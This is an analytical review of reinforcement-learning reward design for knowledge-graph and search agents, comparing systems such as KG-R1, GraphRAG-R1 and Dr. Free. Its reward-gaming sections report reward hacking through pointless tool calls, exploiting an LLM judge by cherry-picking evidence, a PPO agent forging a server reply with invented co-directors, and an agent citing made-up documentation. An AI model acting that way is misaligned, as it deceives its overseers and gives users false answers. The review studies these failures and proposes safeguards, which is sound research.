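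The average gain is smaller on F1, which measures word overlap between the answer and the label. It is 4.6 points (57.2 against 52.6) instead of 7.2. That could be because F1 penalises correct answers worded differently from the label, or because an agent trained on a language model's scores learns to write answers that language models score highly. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the new rewards, since DeepResearcher apparently had no imitation stage.

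None of these results shows how often the final answer depends on the evidence. The perturbation test checks only the "yes" or "no" at the start of a step, so an agent could judge every document accurately, cite the right ones, and still take its answer from memory. To rule that out, the program would have to alter the evidence, let the agent finish, and compare the answers, which takes much longer than recomputing one probability.

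R_support does depend on the answer, but the agent can learn to exploit GPT-4o-mini, the model that judges support. An agent that already has "Portuguese" in memory can also search for any document that mentions it and cite that. The judge would then count the answer as supported, although the agent had chosen the evidence to fit it. Yang and colleagues checked their own judge, which scored only correctness, by comparing 200 of its verdicts with human verdicts. Agreement rose from 89% before training to 95% after it, and the judge accepted no answer that the people rejected. A similar check would be useful here, though it is harder to judge whether evidence supports an answer than whether the answer matches a label.

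### Agents that rely on memory without any training

The reward does not explain all of this, because agents that were not trained by reinforcement learning also fall back on memory. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) measures how often this happens with a score called the Knowledge Grounded Rate. A question scores 1 if the answer comes entirely from running queries on the graph, 0.5 if the graph supplies part of it and the model completes it from memory, and 0 if the model answers from memory alone. The rate is the average over all questions, whether or not the answers are right.

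They compared their system with two earlier ones, Think-on-Graph (ToG) and Plan-on-Graph (PoG). PoG plans its search and revises the plan as it goes. All three work by prompting a language model, in this case GPT-4.1-mini.

| System | WebQSP: F1 | WebQSP: Knowledge Grounded Rate | CWQ: F1 | CWQ: Knowledge Grounded Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 47.7 | 0 | 32.1 | 0 |
| ToG | 57.5 | 56.5 | 41.2 | 30.3 |
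| PoG | 64.0 | 63.3 | 42.2 | 37.1 |
| Chain-of-Relations | 78.0 | 90.4 | 57.8 | 69.1 |

ToG's rate of 30.3 means that it used the graph on between 30.3% and 60.6% of the questions and answered the rest from memory alone. That remaining share is 69.7% if none of its answers were mixed, and 39.4% if none came entirely from the graph. For PoG, the share answered from memory alone is between 25.8% and 62.9%.

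Liu and colleagues trace the problem to how these agents search. ToG and PoG keep only three entities at each step. When asked about directors who worked with Best Actor Oscar winners, they keep three of the 97 winners and miss every director who worked only with the other 94. They also tend to rely on memory to check added requirements, such as a director's nationality.

Chain-of-Relations searches over relations and keeps all the entities they lead to. It then looks for a second chain of relations that expresses the question's requirement, such as a team's fight song. One question asked which team with the fight song "Bow Down to Washington" Nate Robinson played for. The first chain found eight teams, and the second left only Washington Huskies football. ToG made 32 calls to the language model and PoG made 30, but both ended up answering without the graph. Their answer, "University of Washington",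 was marked wrong.

Liu and colleagues' own system relied less on memory on CWQ when it could search further. Raising the limit from two hops to four increased its Knowledge Grounded Rate from 50.3 to 69.1 and its Hits@1 from 47.8 to 67.0. No reward was involved, so at least part of the reliance on memory comes from failed searches. The same may be true of KG-R1, which has a limit of five turns.

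The score records where an answer came from, so an answer from a spurious path gets full credit if the system found it by running a query. Liu and colleagues also multiply the score by F1 to get a combined score, which is 12.5 for ToG on CWQ. Because the combined score is a product of two averages, it cannot show whether the grounded answers were the correct ones. If half of a system's answers came from the graph and were all wrong, and the other half came from memory and were all right, its combined score would be 25, the same as if half the answers from each source were right.

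### Training questions that memory cannot answer

*Dr. Free* (Qian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) approaches the problem through the training questions. One language model writes questions, and another, the solver, learns to answer them by searching Wikipedia. The question-writing model receives a chain of facts from Wikidata and a passage about each entity in the chain. Its reward depends on whether a reader would need all of that evidence to answer the question.

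To compute the reward, a frozen model reads the question with some evidence and assigns a probability to each token of the correct answer. The average logarithm of these probabilities is ℓ. For a question of several hops, the gain is

g = ℓ(all the evidence) − the highest ℓ for any shortcut.

The shortcuts are answering with no evidence, with the starting passage alone, with the results of a single search, or with any one of the other passages alone. The writer's reward for the gain, g, is 3 · tanh(max(0, g) / 3), which is close to g when g is small and positive, and never exceeds 3. The writer also gets a small reward for correct format, but gets no credit for the gain unless the format is correct and a suitable passage contains the answer.

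The question about Ana's brother shows what this favors. The table gives invented probabilities for the correct answer, treated as a single token.

| Evidence | Rui is Portuguese | Rui is Brazilian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Ana's page | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Rui's page | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Both pages | 0.95 | 0.90 |

If a single search returns one of the two pages, the gain is ln(0.95 / 0.85) = 0.11 when Rui is Portuguese and ln(0.90 / 0.50) = 0.59 when he is Brazilian. The writer's reward is about five times as large for the second question. A solver needs questions like the second to learn that Ana's own nationality is the wrong thing to look up.

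Qian and colleagues had a language model check 100 questions from each of three methods. Without any evidence, the model could answer 5% of the questions from Dr. Free and 17% of those from Dr. Zero, an earlier system that rewards the question writer for questions the solver finds difficult. The third method kept Dr. Free's Wikidata chains but used the difficulty reward, and the model could answer 48% of its questions. Building questions from a graph therefore does little by itself to prevent a model from answering from memory.

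The solver also did better. With a 3-billion-parameter model, its average exact match over seven question sets was 0.375, compared with 0.343 when the writer was rewarded for difficulty and 0.330 when the comparison with no evidence was left out. These scores are for searching text, since Dr. Free uses the graph only to write questions. The solver is still rewarded only for its answers, so it can still earn reward by answering from memory when that works, though it sees fewer such questions in training. After each round, the latest solver replaces the frozen model, so the test for shortcuts becomes stricter if training improves the solver's recall.

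### When using memory is acceptable

An agent can't avoid using some memory, since it has to know that a brother is a sibling to choose the right relation. There is also little wrong with guessing an answer and then checking it against the graph, as long as the agent drops the guess when the graph contradicts it. If it guesses that Rui is Portuguese but the graph lists him as Brazilian, it should answer "Brazilian".

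Web search agents do not seem very good at relying on what they retrieve instead of what they remember. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports tests on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions. Without any tools, one model answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. When agents could search, more than half of their queries began from their own ideas instead of something they had retrieved. After they retrieved a document that supported the right answer, they used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

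The opposite failure is to abandon a good answer because a search found nothing. In another test, the researchers removed every document that supported the correct answers but let the agents search the rest. The average score fell to 6.2%, compared with 26.1% for the same models without tools. *LiveBrowseComp* concludes that a robust agent should keep a plausible answer when its search finds no support. That seems right for a general assistant, so a reward that punished every use of memory would go too far.

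Whether a graph agent should answer from memory depends on what the graph is for. If the graph lacks a fact, as in the earlier example of Australia's majority party, an answer from memory is useful so long as the agent says where it came from. If the graph contradicts the model's memory, the agent should normally follow the graph, since people maintain it partly to correct what models have learned. If the graph holds a hospital's records or a company's accounts and the answer isn't there, the agent should say that it found no answer, because a plausible guess could do harm. An answer reward treats all of these cases alike. Liu and colleagues' system at least logs when and why it falls back on memory, which a user would need to know to tell the cases apart.

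## Gaming the rewards given for retrieval

Rewarding a model for retrieving can discourage it from answering from memory, but it also lets the model earn reward with calls that contribute nothing to its answer. Rewarding only the answer risks too little retrieval. The search agent that Wei and colleagues trained this way ended up making no successful searches. In *GraphRAG-R1*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) designed a separate reward to counter each problem and counted the calls their model made with and without each one.

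### Shallow retrieval and over-thinking

GraphRAG-R1 is a 7-billion-parameter model that writes queries in free text. Its retriever, HippoRAG 2, runs personalized PageRank on a graph extracted from documents and returns triples and passages. Yu and colleagues trained the model on 800 questions each from HotpotQA, 2Wiki and MuSiQue. Questions in the first two need facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and each MuSiQue question chains together two to four simple ones. They tested the model on 200 other questions from each set and 1,000 from PopQA, which it had not trained on. Each PopQA question asks for a single Wikidata fact.

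By "shallow retrieval", Yu and colleagues mean that the model makes too few calls, typically one, on a question that needs several. By "over-thinking", they mean that it makes unnecessarily many and wastes computation. A single reward for retrieving at all, they argue, teaches the model to call once, while a fixed reward for every call invites unnecessary ones. Their compromise is Progressive Retrieval Attenuation (PRA), in which each call earns less than the one before. For n calls, the reward is

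R_n = R₀ + R₀k + R₀k² + … + R₀kⁿ⁻¹,

where R₀ is the reward for the first call and k is a decay factor between 0 and 1. The total always stays below R₀ / (1 − k).

Against over-thinking they use Cost-Aware F1 (CAF), which shrinks the answer reward with the number of calls N:

R_CAF = F1 · a · e^(−bN).

With the paper's values, a = 2 and b = 0.1, each call reduces the reward for a given answer by about 9.5%. Another call therefore increases the reward only if it raises F1 by more than 10.5%, for example from 0.50 to above 0.553.

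The table shows the rewards for the first three calls when R₀ is 0.5, the value used in the experiments. The last column assumes a fully correct answer.

| Call | PRA with k = 0.5: this call (total) | PRA with k = 1: this call (total) | CAF after this call |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 (0.5) | 0.5 (0.5) | 1.81 |
| Second | 0.25 (0.75) | 0.5 (1.0) | 1.64 |
| Third | 0.125 (0.875) | 0.5 (1.5) | 1.48 |

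The table includes a k = 1 column because Yu and colleagues list k = 1 as their setting, although their definition requires k to be less than 1. They note that at k = 1 the formula becomes a plain sum of rewards, the design they warn against. Unless the listed value is a misprint, their experiments did not test attenuation.

Even with a smaller k, GRPO can undo the attenuation, because it divides by the spread of rewards within each group. Suppose k is 0.5, two rollouts make five calls and two make six. Their PRA rewards are nearly equal, at 0.969 and 0.984. But if their other rewards are the same, their advantages are −1 and +1, as if the PRA rewards had been 0 and 1. GRPO then reinforces the sixth call as strongly as it would the second in a similar group. Attenuation can restrain the model only if another reward penalizes the extra calls within the same group.

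The question about Ana's brother shows that CAF has a weakness too. Following the path through Rui takes at least two calls, looking up Ana's own nationality takes one, and guessing takes none. All three give the answer "Portuguese", and they earn 1.64, 1.81 and 2 respectively. In a group of these three and one wrong answer, the advantages are +0.35 for the correct path, +0.56 for the shortcut and +0.80 for the guess, whereas a plain answer reward would give each +0.58. A reward meant to save computation thus favours the shortest route to the answer, as the time bonus in RouteRAG does.

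The format reward, which adds 0.5 for correct format, may offset some of this, because the format description includes an instruction to retrieve through explicit queries. If a rollout without a query loses the 0.5, the correct path earns 2.14, which is more than the guess earns but still less than the shortcut's 2.31.

### Three stages of training

Yu and colleagues apply PRA and CAF in separate stages. They first have another language model write example rollouts in the required format, and train their model to imitate these. Next they train the model by reinforcement learning with the format reward and PRA, so that it learns to call the retriever. In the final stage they replace PRA with CAF and keep the format reward.

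During the middle stage, the reward does not depend on the answer, so a model that sent the same useless query five times would earn a higher reward than one that found the answer in two calls. Yu and colleagues accept this because they regard the stage as preparation and rely on CAF to remove the surplus calls later. However, CAF can remove too many calls. When they repeated the training with Llama-3-8B, they used PRA in the final stage as well, to encourage that model to retrieve.

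When the two rewards are added together, the decay factor k determines when the model should stop making calls. With k = 0.5 and a correct answer, the second call adds 0.25 from PRA and reduces CAF by 0.17, while the third adds 0.125 and reduces CAF by 0.16, so the total reward is highest at two calls. With k = 1, every call adds 0.5 and reduces CAF by at most 0.19, so the total keeps rising with each call. Setting k to 0.5 still doesn't prevent the shortcut, since a model could look up Ana's nationality, add a pointless second call and earn as much as it would by following the correct path.

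Yu and colleagues trained one version with all the rewards mixed from the start. Its F1 was 3.3 to 11.9 points lower across all four test sets. A second measure, apparently the share of responses in the correct format, fell from 92% to 71% on HotpotQA. They attribute the decline to conflicting reward signals. A simpler explanation is that, with k = 1, two or three calls earned so much reward that the 0.5 for format hardly mattered.

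### Did the model make calls for the reward?

The main ablation removes PRA, CAF or both. Each cell gives F1, then the average number of calls per question.

| Version | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2Wiki | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 38.0 / 1.94 | 20.1 / 2.36 | 32.2 / 2.05 | 35.0 / 1.49 |
| No PRA | 33.9 / 1.77 | 14.5 / 2.22 | 31.6 / 1.75 | 31.4 / 1.32 |
| No CAF | 28.4 / 2.33 | 19.8 / 2.80 | 22.2 / 2.36 | 27.0 / 2.05 |
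| Neither | 33.3 / 1.83 | 15.3 / 2.26 | 28.9 / 1.94 | 30.1 / 1.37 |

Without PRA, the model makes 0.14 to 0.30 fewer calls per question and scores lower, which Yu and colleagues take as evidence of shallow retrieval. The effect is mild, though. None of the versions settles into stopping after one call, and even the one with neither reward averages 1.83 calls on HotpotQA.

The evidence for unnecessary calls is better. Without CAF, the model makes more calls on every test set and scores worse than with neither reward on three of the four. On the fourth, MuSiQue, whose questions need the most steps, its F1 is 4.5 points higher. PopQA is the clearest case of unnecessary calls, because one fact should be enough to answer each question, yet this version makes about two calls. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model was reward hacking by making calls to collect the reward for them. If so, it was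 far from exploiting that reward fully, since it averaged at most 2.8 calls.

The drop in F1 may also have occurred because CAF contains the only term that depends on the answer, so removing it may have left the model with no reward for answering well. The paper does not specify whether a plain F1 reward replaced it. F1 also depends heavily on wording, and a model that never trained on it may be less likely to give short answers that match the label. On HotpotQA, the full system's F1 is 10.5 points higher than that of the same base model using HippoRAG 2 without this training, but when a language model judges correctness, the full system scores 52% and the untrained one 53%. The ablation reports only F1, so the drop could reflect worse answers or just longer ones.

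Three of the test sets have only 200 questions each, so a score of 35 on them has a standard error of about 3 points. The 0.7-point effect of PRA on 2Wiki is therefore too small to distinguish from noise, and the four-point effect on HotpotQA is uncertain. The PopQA results are more reliable because they come from 1,000 questions.

Yu and colleagues also conclude that the two rewards teach the model to match its retrieval to the difficulty of the question, since it makes the most calls on MuSiQue and the fewest on PopQA. But the order of the four test sets by number of calls is the same for the version with neither reward, so the model seems to adjust to the question without them.

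### Rewarding calls only when the answer is right

A more direct test of paying for tool use comes from a different task, the training of judge models. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, trained a model to compare two long answers to a question, search Wikipedia, scientific papers or medical literature for evidence, and pick the better answer. Its reward is

R = R_EM + sign(R_EM) · λ · R_tool,

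where R_EM is 1 for the right verdict and 0 otherwise, R_tool rewards choosing the right tools, and λ is 0.5. The sign term acts as a gate. It is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the model earns nothing for tool use when its verdict is wrong.

When Hu and colleagues rewarded only the verdict, the model became what they call lazy, avoiding its tools, writing shorter responses and judging less accurately. When they kept the tool reward but removed the gate, it searched excessively during and after training. They suspect this was because it received strong rewards for tool use even when its verdict was wrong. Doubling λ with the gate in place made no significant difference, so the gate seems to matter more than the size of the reward.

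Both halves of the dilemma therefore appeared in one model on one task, which is stronger evidence than the GraphRAG-R1 ablation provides. However, the task may exaggerate the laziness, because a judge choosing between two answers is right half the time by chance, whereas a random guess at a Freebase entity is almost never right. Flawed reasoning succeeds more often on the judging task, so, in the terms of Wen and colleagues' theorem, an answer reward discourages it less.

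*LexiHorizon (2026)*, which trains agents for long searches, uses a similar gate and adds a cap. The bonus for effort grows with the number of tool calls up to 30, and disappears if the answer earns no reward. This removes the incentive to pad a failed search, but extra calls can still raise the reward for a successful one. If every rollout in a GRPO group answers correctly, the bonus may be the only difference in their rewards, in which case the rollout with the most calls, up to 30, gets the highest advantage.

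*SAAS* (2026) addresses the opposite problem and penalises searches, again only when the answer is fully correct. If a question needs no search, each search lowers the reward by a fixed amount α. If it does need searching, only searches beyond a minimum number, N_min, lower the reward. With α = 0.1 and N_min = 2, a correct answer would earn 0.8 after four searches and the full reward of 1 after two. Unlike CAF, this need not penalise the path through Rui for being longer than the shortcut, but that depends on how N_min is set. If the shortest successful rollout determined N_min, a shortcut would lower it to 1, and the correct path would again be penalised.

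A retrieval reward can go wrong even when it doesn't count calls. *SAGE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rewarded agents for rewriting search queries to retrieve better documents, but the agents tended to copy the original query, which already scored well.

### Writing the server's reply

A model can also be rewarded for retrieval without retrieving anything, by writing the server's reply itself. Only markers separate real replies from the model's own text, and a model that has seen many replies can imitate them convincingly.

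*Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* shows this happening when the KG-R1 team replaced GRPO with PPO. Asked who directed the film *Inception*, the agent wrote a valid query for the film's director. A real reply would have named Christopher Nolan, but the agent made up a reply in the server's format that listed Nolan, Barack Obama, Elon Musk, Albert Einstein and Michael Jordan. It then answered that Nolan had directed the film with creative input from the other four as co-directors.

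This differs from tool-call hacking, in which the model makes real calls and ignores the results. Here the false evidence shaped the answer and made it worse. If the model had remembered the right director, that would explain Nolan's name but not the other four.

The reason training would reinforce such a reply is unclear, since an answer with one correct name out of five has an F1 of only 1/3. However, the main text of the KG-R1 paper describes the answer reward as a right-or-wrong check, while its appendix uses F1. A lenient check that accepted any correct name would not penalise the other four, and a longer list would be more likely to include a labelled answer.

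The KG-R1 paper points to PPO's critic, which predicts the reward, and reports that it could not distinguish invented results from real ones. PPO can use changes in the critic's prediction to decide which parts of a rollout deserve credit. If the critic has learned that a list of plausible names usually precedes a high reward, its prediction also rises after an invented list, and the text that caused the rise may get credit before the answer is checked. How much this matters depends on how far PPO is set to rely on the critic. GRPO has no critic, but it can still reinforce an invented reply if the final reward is high.

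The PPO agent also scored much lower on Hits@1, but the PPO run also set the weight of the turn rewards to zero, which makes the comparison less direct. The middle row, from the earlier ablation, is a fairer baseline.

| Training | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with turn rewards | 82.75 | 65.31 |
| GRPO without turn rewards | 69.29 | 52.03 |
| PPO without turn rewards | 59.62 | 35.66 |

PPO scores 23.1 points lower than the full system on WebQSP and 29.7 points lower on CWQ. Compared with GRPO without turn rewards, it scores 9.7 and 16.4 points lower. Fabrication may explain part of the second gap, but the KG-R1 paper gives examples without reporting how often the agent invented results. A poorly trained critic could lower the scores in other ways, such as by crediting the wrong queries.

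The missing turn rewards may also have contributed to the fabrication, because without the reward for valid queries, the agent has less incentive to let the server reply. PPO does not always fail in this way. In Wei and colleagues' comparison, it successfully trained a text search agent on the answer reward alone.

### Keeping the model's text apart from the server's

The simplest safeguard is to pause the model as soon as it closes a query. In GraphRAG-R1, the closing marker pauses generation, the program runs the retriever, and the model resumes only after the real result is in place, so it cannot invent the reply to that query. The invented list in the *Inception* example comes straight after a complete query, which suggests that the PPO run lacked such a pause or that the pause failed. A model could still write the marker for a result without sending a query first, so the program also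 has to reject or delete any result that the model writes itself.

Another safeguard is to mask retrieved text so that it doesn't count toward the training loss, as both GraphRAG-R1 and KG-R1 do. Suppose a successful rollout contains 100 tokens from the model and 400 from the server. Without the mask, training would raise the probability of all 500, and four fifths of the update would teach the model to imitate the server's output, which is the skill it needs to forge retrieved results convincingly. In failed rollouts, training would lower the probability of accurate facts because they appeared before a wrong answer. The KG-R1 paper describes the mask as part of its GRPO objective but does not specify whether the PPO run, which used the training library's default settings, kept it.

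Yu and colleagues mask everything between the markers for retrieved documents. If a model managed to write those markers itself, the mask would also cover the text it invented between them, and a low reward would not make that text less likely. The program can avoid this by recording which tokens came from the server and masking only those, so that training can discourage invented text.

Masking does not affect how the program scores the rollout, so the program should take the retrieval reward from the server's log. Suppose that, of four attempts at the question about Ana's brother, one follows the correct path, one takes the shortcut, one invents a triple giving Rui's nationality as Portuguese, and one answers wrongly without retrieving anything relevant. Each attempt earns 1 point for a correct answer and 1 for retrieving it. If the program searches the whole text for "Portuguese", the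 first three all earn 2 and have an advantage of +0.577. If it searches the log, the attempt with the invented triple earns only 1 and its advantage falls to −0.302. KG-R1 defines its retrieval reward over the path the server executed, which fits the log-based version. The log should also be the source for counting calls for PRA or CAF, and for any language model that judges whether the evidence supports an answer.

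The log cannot show whether the model describes a genuine result honestly. In one of the KG-R1 paper's examples from Wikidata, the agent asks about the name "Solberg" and the server returns "Latin script" for the relation P282. The agent then writes that, "according to the API documentation", this relation corresponds to an object's name. Its instructions include no such documentation, and P282 records a writing system. None of these safeguards would catch the invented source, because the query was real, the server's reply was unaltered, and the agent made up the source afterwards in its own reasoning.

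## What the accuracy gains show

KG-R1, with 3 billion parameters, scores about as well as the best prompted system in its comparison, which uses a model with 235 billion. The table gives Hits@1 from *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning*. RoG, from *Reasoning on Graphs*, has a fine-tuned planner, and PoG is Plan-on-Graph. ReKnoS is a prompted system that groups related relations so that the model can explore several paths at once.

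| System | Model | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 21.37 | 16.63 |
| RoG | Qwen3, 235 billion | 81.68 | 48.94 |
| PoG | Qwen3, 235 billion | 79.13 | 44.69 |
| ReKnoS | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 61.22 | 53.45 |
| ReKnoS | Qwen3, 235 billion | 84.73 | 65.63 |
| KG-R1 | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 82.75 | 65.31 |
| KG-R1 | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 82.44 | 65.85 |

The larger ReKnoS scores 2.0 points higher than the small KG-R1 on WebQSP and 0.3 higher on CWQ. These leads are weak evidence that it is more accurate, because its scores have standard deviations of 1.8 and 4.9 over five runs. KG-R1's standard deviations are only 0.04 and 0.14, but it chooses its words deterministically during testing, so the five runs probably repeat the test on one trained model. In that case, they don't show how much retraining would change the score. KG-R1 is also cheaper to run, since it generates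 about 309 tokens per WebQSP question, compared with 592 for the larger ReKnoS.

The comparison is uneven, however, because KG-R1 trained on 3,098 WebQSP questions or 24,649 CWQ questions of the same kind as the test questions, while ReKnoS relies on prompts. Training can give a small model information unavailable to a large one, such as which of two nearly synonymous Freebase relations the annotators preferred. The result is good evidence that training can make up for a large difference in model size on a familiar type of question.

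The KG-R1 paper reports that a 7-billion-parameter version did no better than the smaller one, and concludes that the gains come mainly from the learned retrieval policy and not from model size. But the larger model was trained with 8 rollouts per question instead of 16 and with double the penalty for drifting from the reference model, and either change could have lowered its score. Both versions may also be close to the highest score the labels allow. In Graph-R1, average F1 does rise with model size, from 40.1 with 1.5 billion parameters to 51.3 with 3 billion and 57.8 with 7 billion.

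### What reinforcement learning itself adds

The fairest way to measure the effect of training is to test the same model before and after it. Wang and Yu come closest with KG-Hopper. They tested Qwen2.5-7B in four forms on eight datasets. The last column below is the plain mean over all eight.

| Qwen2.5-7B | WebQSP | CWQ | Mean of eight sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no graph | 46.97 | 31.25 | 38.3 |
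| Prompted, with the graph | 72.60 | 44.82 | 60.6 |
| After imitation training | 74.80 | 51.84 | 65.4 |
| After reinforcement learning | 83.20 | 61.07 | 72.3 |

Access to the graph adds 22.4 points on average, imitation adds 4.8 and reinforcement learning adds 6.9. With Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning adds 6.5 points over imitation, so the effect is not limited to one model. However, Wang and Yu built 500 examples for imitation but sampled 2,000 questions for reinforcement learning, all from the same eight datasets they used for testing. More imitation examples might have closed part of the gap.

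Most of the gain depends on the answer reward. Without it, the mean falls to 64.4, a point below imitation alone. Removing the reward for sound reasoning lowers the mean by only 2.0 points, and removing the reward for searching or for correct format lowers it by less than half a point each. Wang and Yu write that the reasoning reward matters most, but in their table removing the answer reward lowers the mean more. The rewards meant to improve the search therefore contribute little to accuracy. When GPT-4o judged the answers from its own knowledge, without labels, the mean was 67.3, still slightly better than imitation.

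GRAIL gives nearly the opposite result. Chang and colleagues compared imitation alone with two kinds of reinforcement learning and measured the share of answers that GPT-4 graded as equivalent to the label. MetaQA is a set of questions about films.

| Training | WebQSP | CWQ | MetaQA, two hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 41.77 | 13.39 | 35.93 |
| Then reinforcement learning on outcomes | 41.83 | 13.47 | 34.97 |
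| Then reinforcement learning on labelled steps | 44.29 | 23.62 | 63.17 |

Rewarding only the outcome added essentially nothing in GRAIL. Reward on Path's generator also did not improve with a plain answer reward after learning from well-chosen paths. KG-Hopper may differ because GRAIL's imitation stage was much larger, with 9,035 examples, and the model may already have learned from it what an answer reward could teach.

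The labelled steps helped GRAIL, but a stronger proprietary model supplied the labels. Much of the gain in the last row may therefore come from that model's knowledge, transferred through rewards instead of examples. The labels also had to be clean. Without the filter that keeps only the shortest successful explorations, accuracy on WebQSP fell to 16.46, far below the score without any reinforcement learning.

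The *Graph-R1* experiments suggest that the effect of training depends on model size. Luo and colleagues report four measures, averaged here over 2Wiki and HotpotQA. Retrieval similarity measures how relevant the retrieved text is, and the quality score is an overall evaluation of the written answer.

| Model | Exact match | F1 | Retrieval similarity | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, untrained | 3.1 | 10.7 | 12.3 | 52.9 |
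| 3 billion, trained | 50.4 | 57.2 | 55.3 | 77.0 |
| 7 billion, untrained | 1.6 | 17.8 | 54.2 | 77.4 |
| 7 billion, trained | 56.3 | 63.9 | 55.8 | 81.2 |

The untrained 3-billion-parameter model barely retrieves anything useful, so training taught it to use the search tool. The larger model retrieves almost as well before training as after it, and the quality of its answers rises by only 3.9 points, while exact match rises from 1.6 to 56.3. Much of that jump probably comes from changes in how the model words its answers. A model that replies "Rui is Portuguese" when the label is "Portuguese" is right, but it scores 0 on exact match and 0.5 on F1. The quality score also covers qualities such as relevance and coherence, so it may understate a real gain in correctness. The exact-match scores for each dataset are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests that Luo and colleagues used 128 questions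 per set, enough to establish the large differences but not the small ones.

Gong and colleagues report that reinforcement learning improved on imitation for every model they tried with Temp-R1. Their ablations on MULTITQ show that the results depend heavily on the details of the training.

| Version of Temp-R1 | All questions | Simple | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 78.0 | 88.8 | 55.0 |
| No separate planning, filtering and ranking | 62.0 | 72.9 | 38.8 |
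| No imitation stage | 58.2 | 70.3 | 32.5 |
| No hard-questions-first curriculum | 55.6 | 75.0 | 14.3 |

Dropping the curriculum lowers the score on hard questions by about 41 points, even though the reward stays the same. Gong and colleagues attribute this to the shortcut of answering after a single search. That would explain the drop on hard questions, but not the 14-point drop on simple ones, where searching once should work well. The model trained without the curriculum seems to have learned less in general.

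Temp-R1 scores about the same overall as PoK, an earlier system that combines supervised training with plans written by GPT-4o and scores 77.9. Its advantage is on the hard questions, where PoK scores 40.9 and MemoTime, the best earlier system, scores 45.9. Temp-R1 scores 9.1 points higher than MemoTime on these questions, which is the "19.8%" improvement in the abstract by Gong and colleagues when calculated as a percentage of MemoTime's score.

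### New ability or more reliable use of an old one

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. Higher accuracy is compatible with both. For example, a model that answers a question correctly in 5% of its attempts has a 99.4% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Training that raises the 5% to 80% greatly improves accuracy on a question the model could already answer. The usual test therefore gives the trained and untrained models many attempts at each question and counts the questions that each model answers correctly at least once.

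In support of the reliability explanation, Chang and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Yue and others, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, for the view that reinforcement learning is especially good at guiding a model's choice among paths. The 2026 experiments on factual recall in *Beyond Reasoning* are consistent with this view, since training mostly brought out answers the model could already produce.

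The main evidence on the other side comes from 2025 work on mathematics by Wen and colleagues. Their trained model kept its lead over the untrained model, even with many attempts, when both the reasoning and the answer had to be right. The two sides may partly be measuring different things. When only the answer counts, an untrained model can guess correctly by luck in hundreds of attempts and appear more able than it is. This would be a serious problem on graph questions. A model that guessed at random among 200 nationalities would have a 99% chance of being right at least once in 1,000 attempts.

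GRPO has nothing to reinforce when every rollout in a group fails, so in any single update an answer reward can only strengthen something the model already does occasionally. But each improvement changes what the model tries next, so after hundreds of updates the model may follow paths that the original model would almost never have found.

It is still unclear whether training makes graph agents more reliable or teaches them a new skill, because the comparisons above score only one answer per question. The 7-billion-parameter Graph-R1 seems to have become more reliable, since its retrieval was already good before training. The 3-billion-parameter version seems more likely to have learned a new skill, but it must have made some useful queries from the start, or it would have had little to learn from. A convincing test would give both versions many attempts at each question and check the paths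 as well as the answers.

### Transfer to new questions and graphs

Accuracy on unfamiliar material is better evidence of a general skill than accuracy on questions like those in training. The KG-R1 paper tests the agent trained on WebQSP on four other question sets, replacing the graph behind the server but doing no further training. SimpleQA and GrailQA use Freebase, as WebQSP does, while T-REx and QALD-10en use Wikidata. The fifth column is the paper's average, which weights every question equally. The last column is the plain mean of the four sets.

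| System | SimpleQA | GrailQA | T-REx | QALD-10en | Average by question | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KG-R1, trained on WebQSP | 69.18 | 68.55 | 83.38 | 41.96 | 77.50 | 65.8 |
| KG-R1, trained on CWQ | 57.31 | 64.84 | 80.10 | 34.74 | 72.82 | 59.2 |
| PoG, 7 billion | 66.38 | 69.88 | 75.69 | 46.07 | 72.28 | 64.5 |
| PoG, 235 billion | 67.90 | 77.93 | 78.75 | 52.55 | 75.97 | 69.3 |
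| ToG, 7 billion | 52.37 | 54.73 | 58.55 | 50.95 | 56.84 | 54.2 |
| RoG, 235 billion | 18.93 | 18.10 | 37.31 | 37.54 | 32.19 | 28.0 |

KG-R1 beats PoG with the 235-billion-parameter model by 1.5 points on the team's average, which weights each dataset by its number of questions. T-REx has 68% of that weight because it supplies 5,000 of the 7,333 questions. If each dataset counts equally, KG-R1 is 3.5 points behind, but that average is also flawed because it gives the 333 questions of QALD-10en as much weight as all of T-REx. Either way, it is impressive that a 3-billion-parameter model trained on one dataset comes close to PoG with a model 78 times as large, and roughly matches PoG with a 7-billion-parameter model.

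However, the skill that KG-R1 transfers may be fairly simple. A typical T-REx question, such as "What is the occupation of Albert Einstein?", names the relation and needs a single lookup. The questions in QALD-10en are hand-written and more varied, and KG-R1 scores lower on them than both ToG and PoG do with a 7-billion-parameter model. With 333 questions, the standard error is about 2.7 points, so the nine-point gap to ToG is unlikely to be due to chance. Of the two Wikidata sets, only T-REx shows especially large gains from transfer, although the KG-R1 team writes that both do.

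The agent trained on CWQ also transfers worse than the one trained on WebQSP on all four sets. CWQ has about eight times as many training questions, and they are more complex. If training taught a general skill in multi-step search, the agent trained on CWQ should have transferred better. Perhaps it adapted to CWQ's templates.

Some of the transfer may come from KG-R1's four queries, which let it look up relations on any graph, rather than from its training. RoG's planner writes out relation paths that it learned by imitation, and RoG's score falls from 81.68 on WebQSP to 18.93 on SimpleQA, although both datasets use Freebase. There is no comparison with the untrained 3-billion-parameter model using the same four queries on the same four sets.

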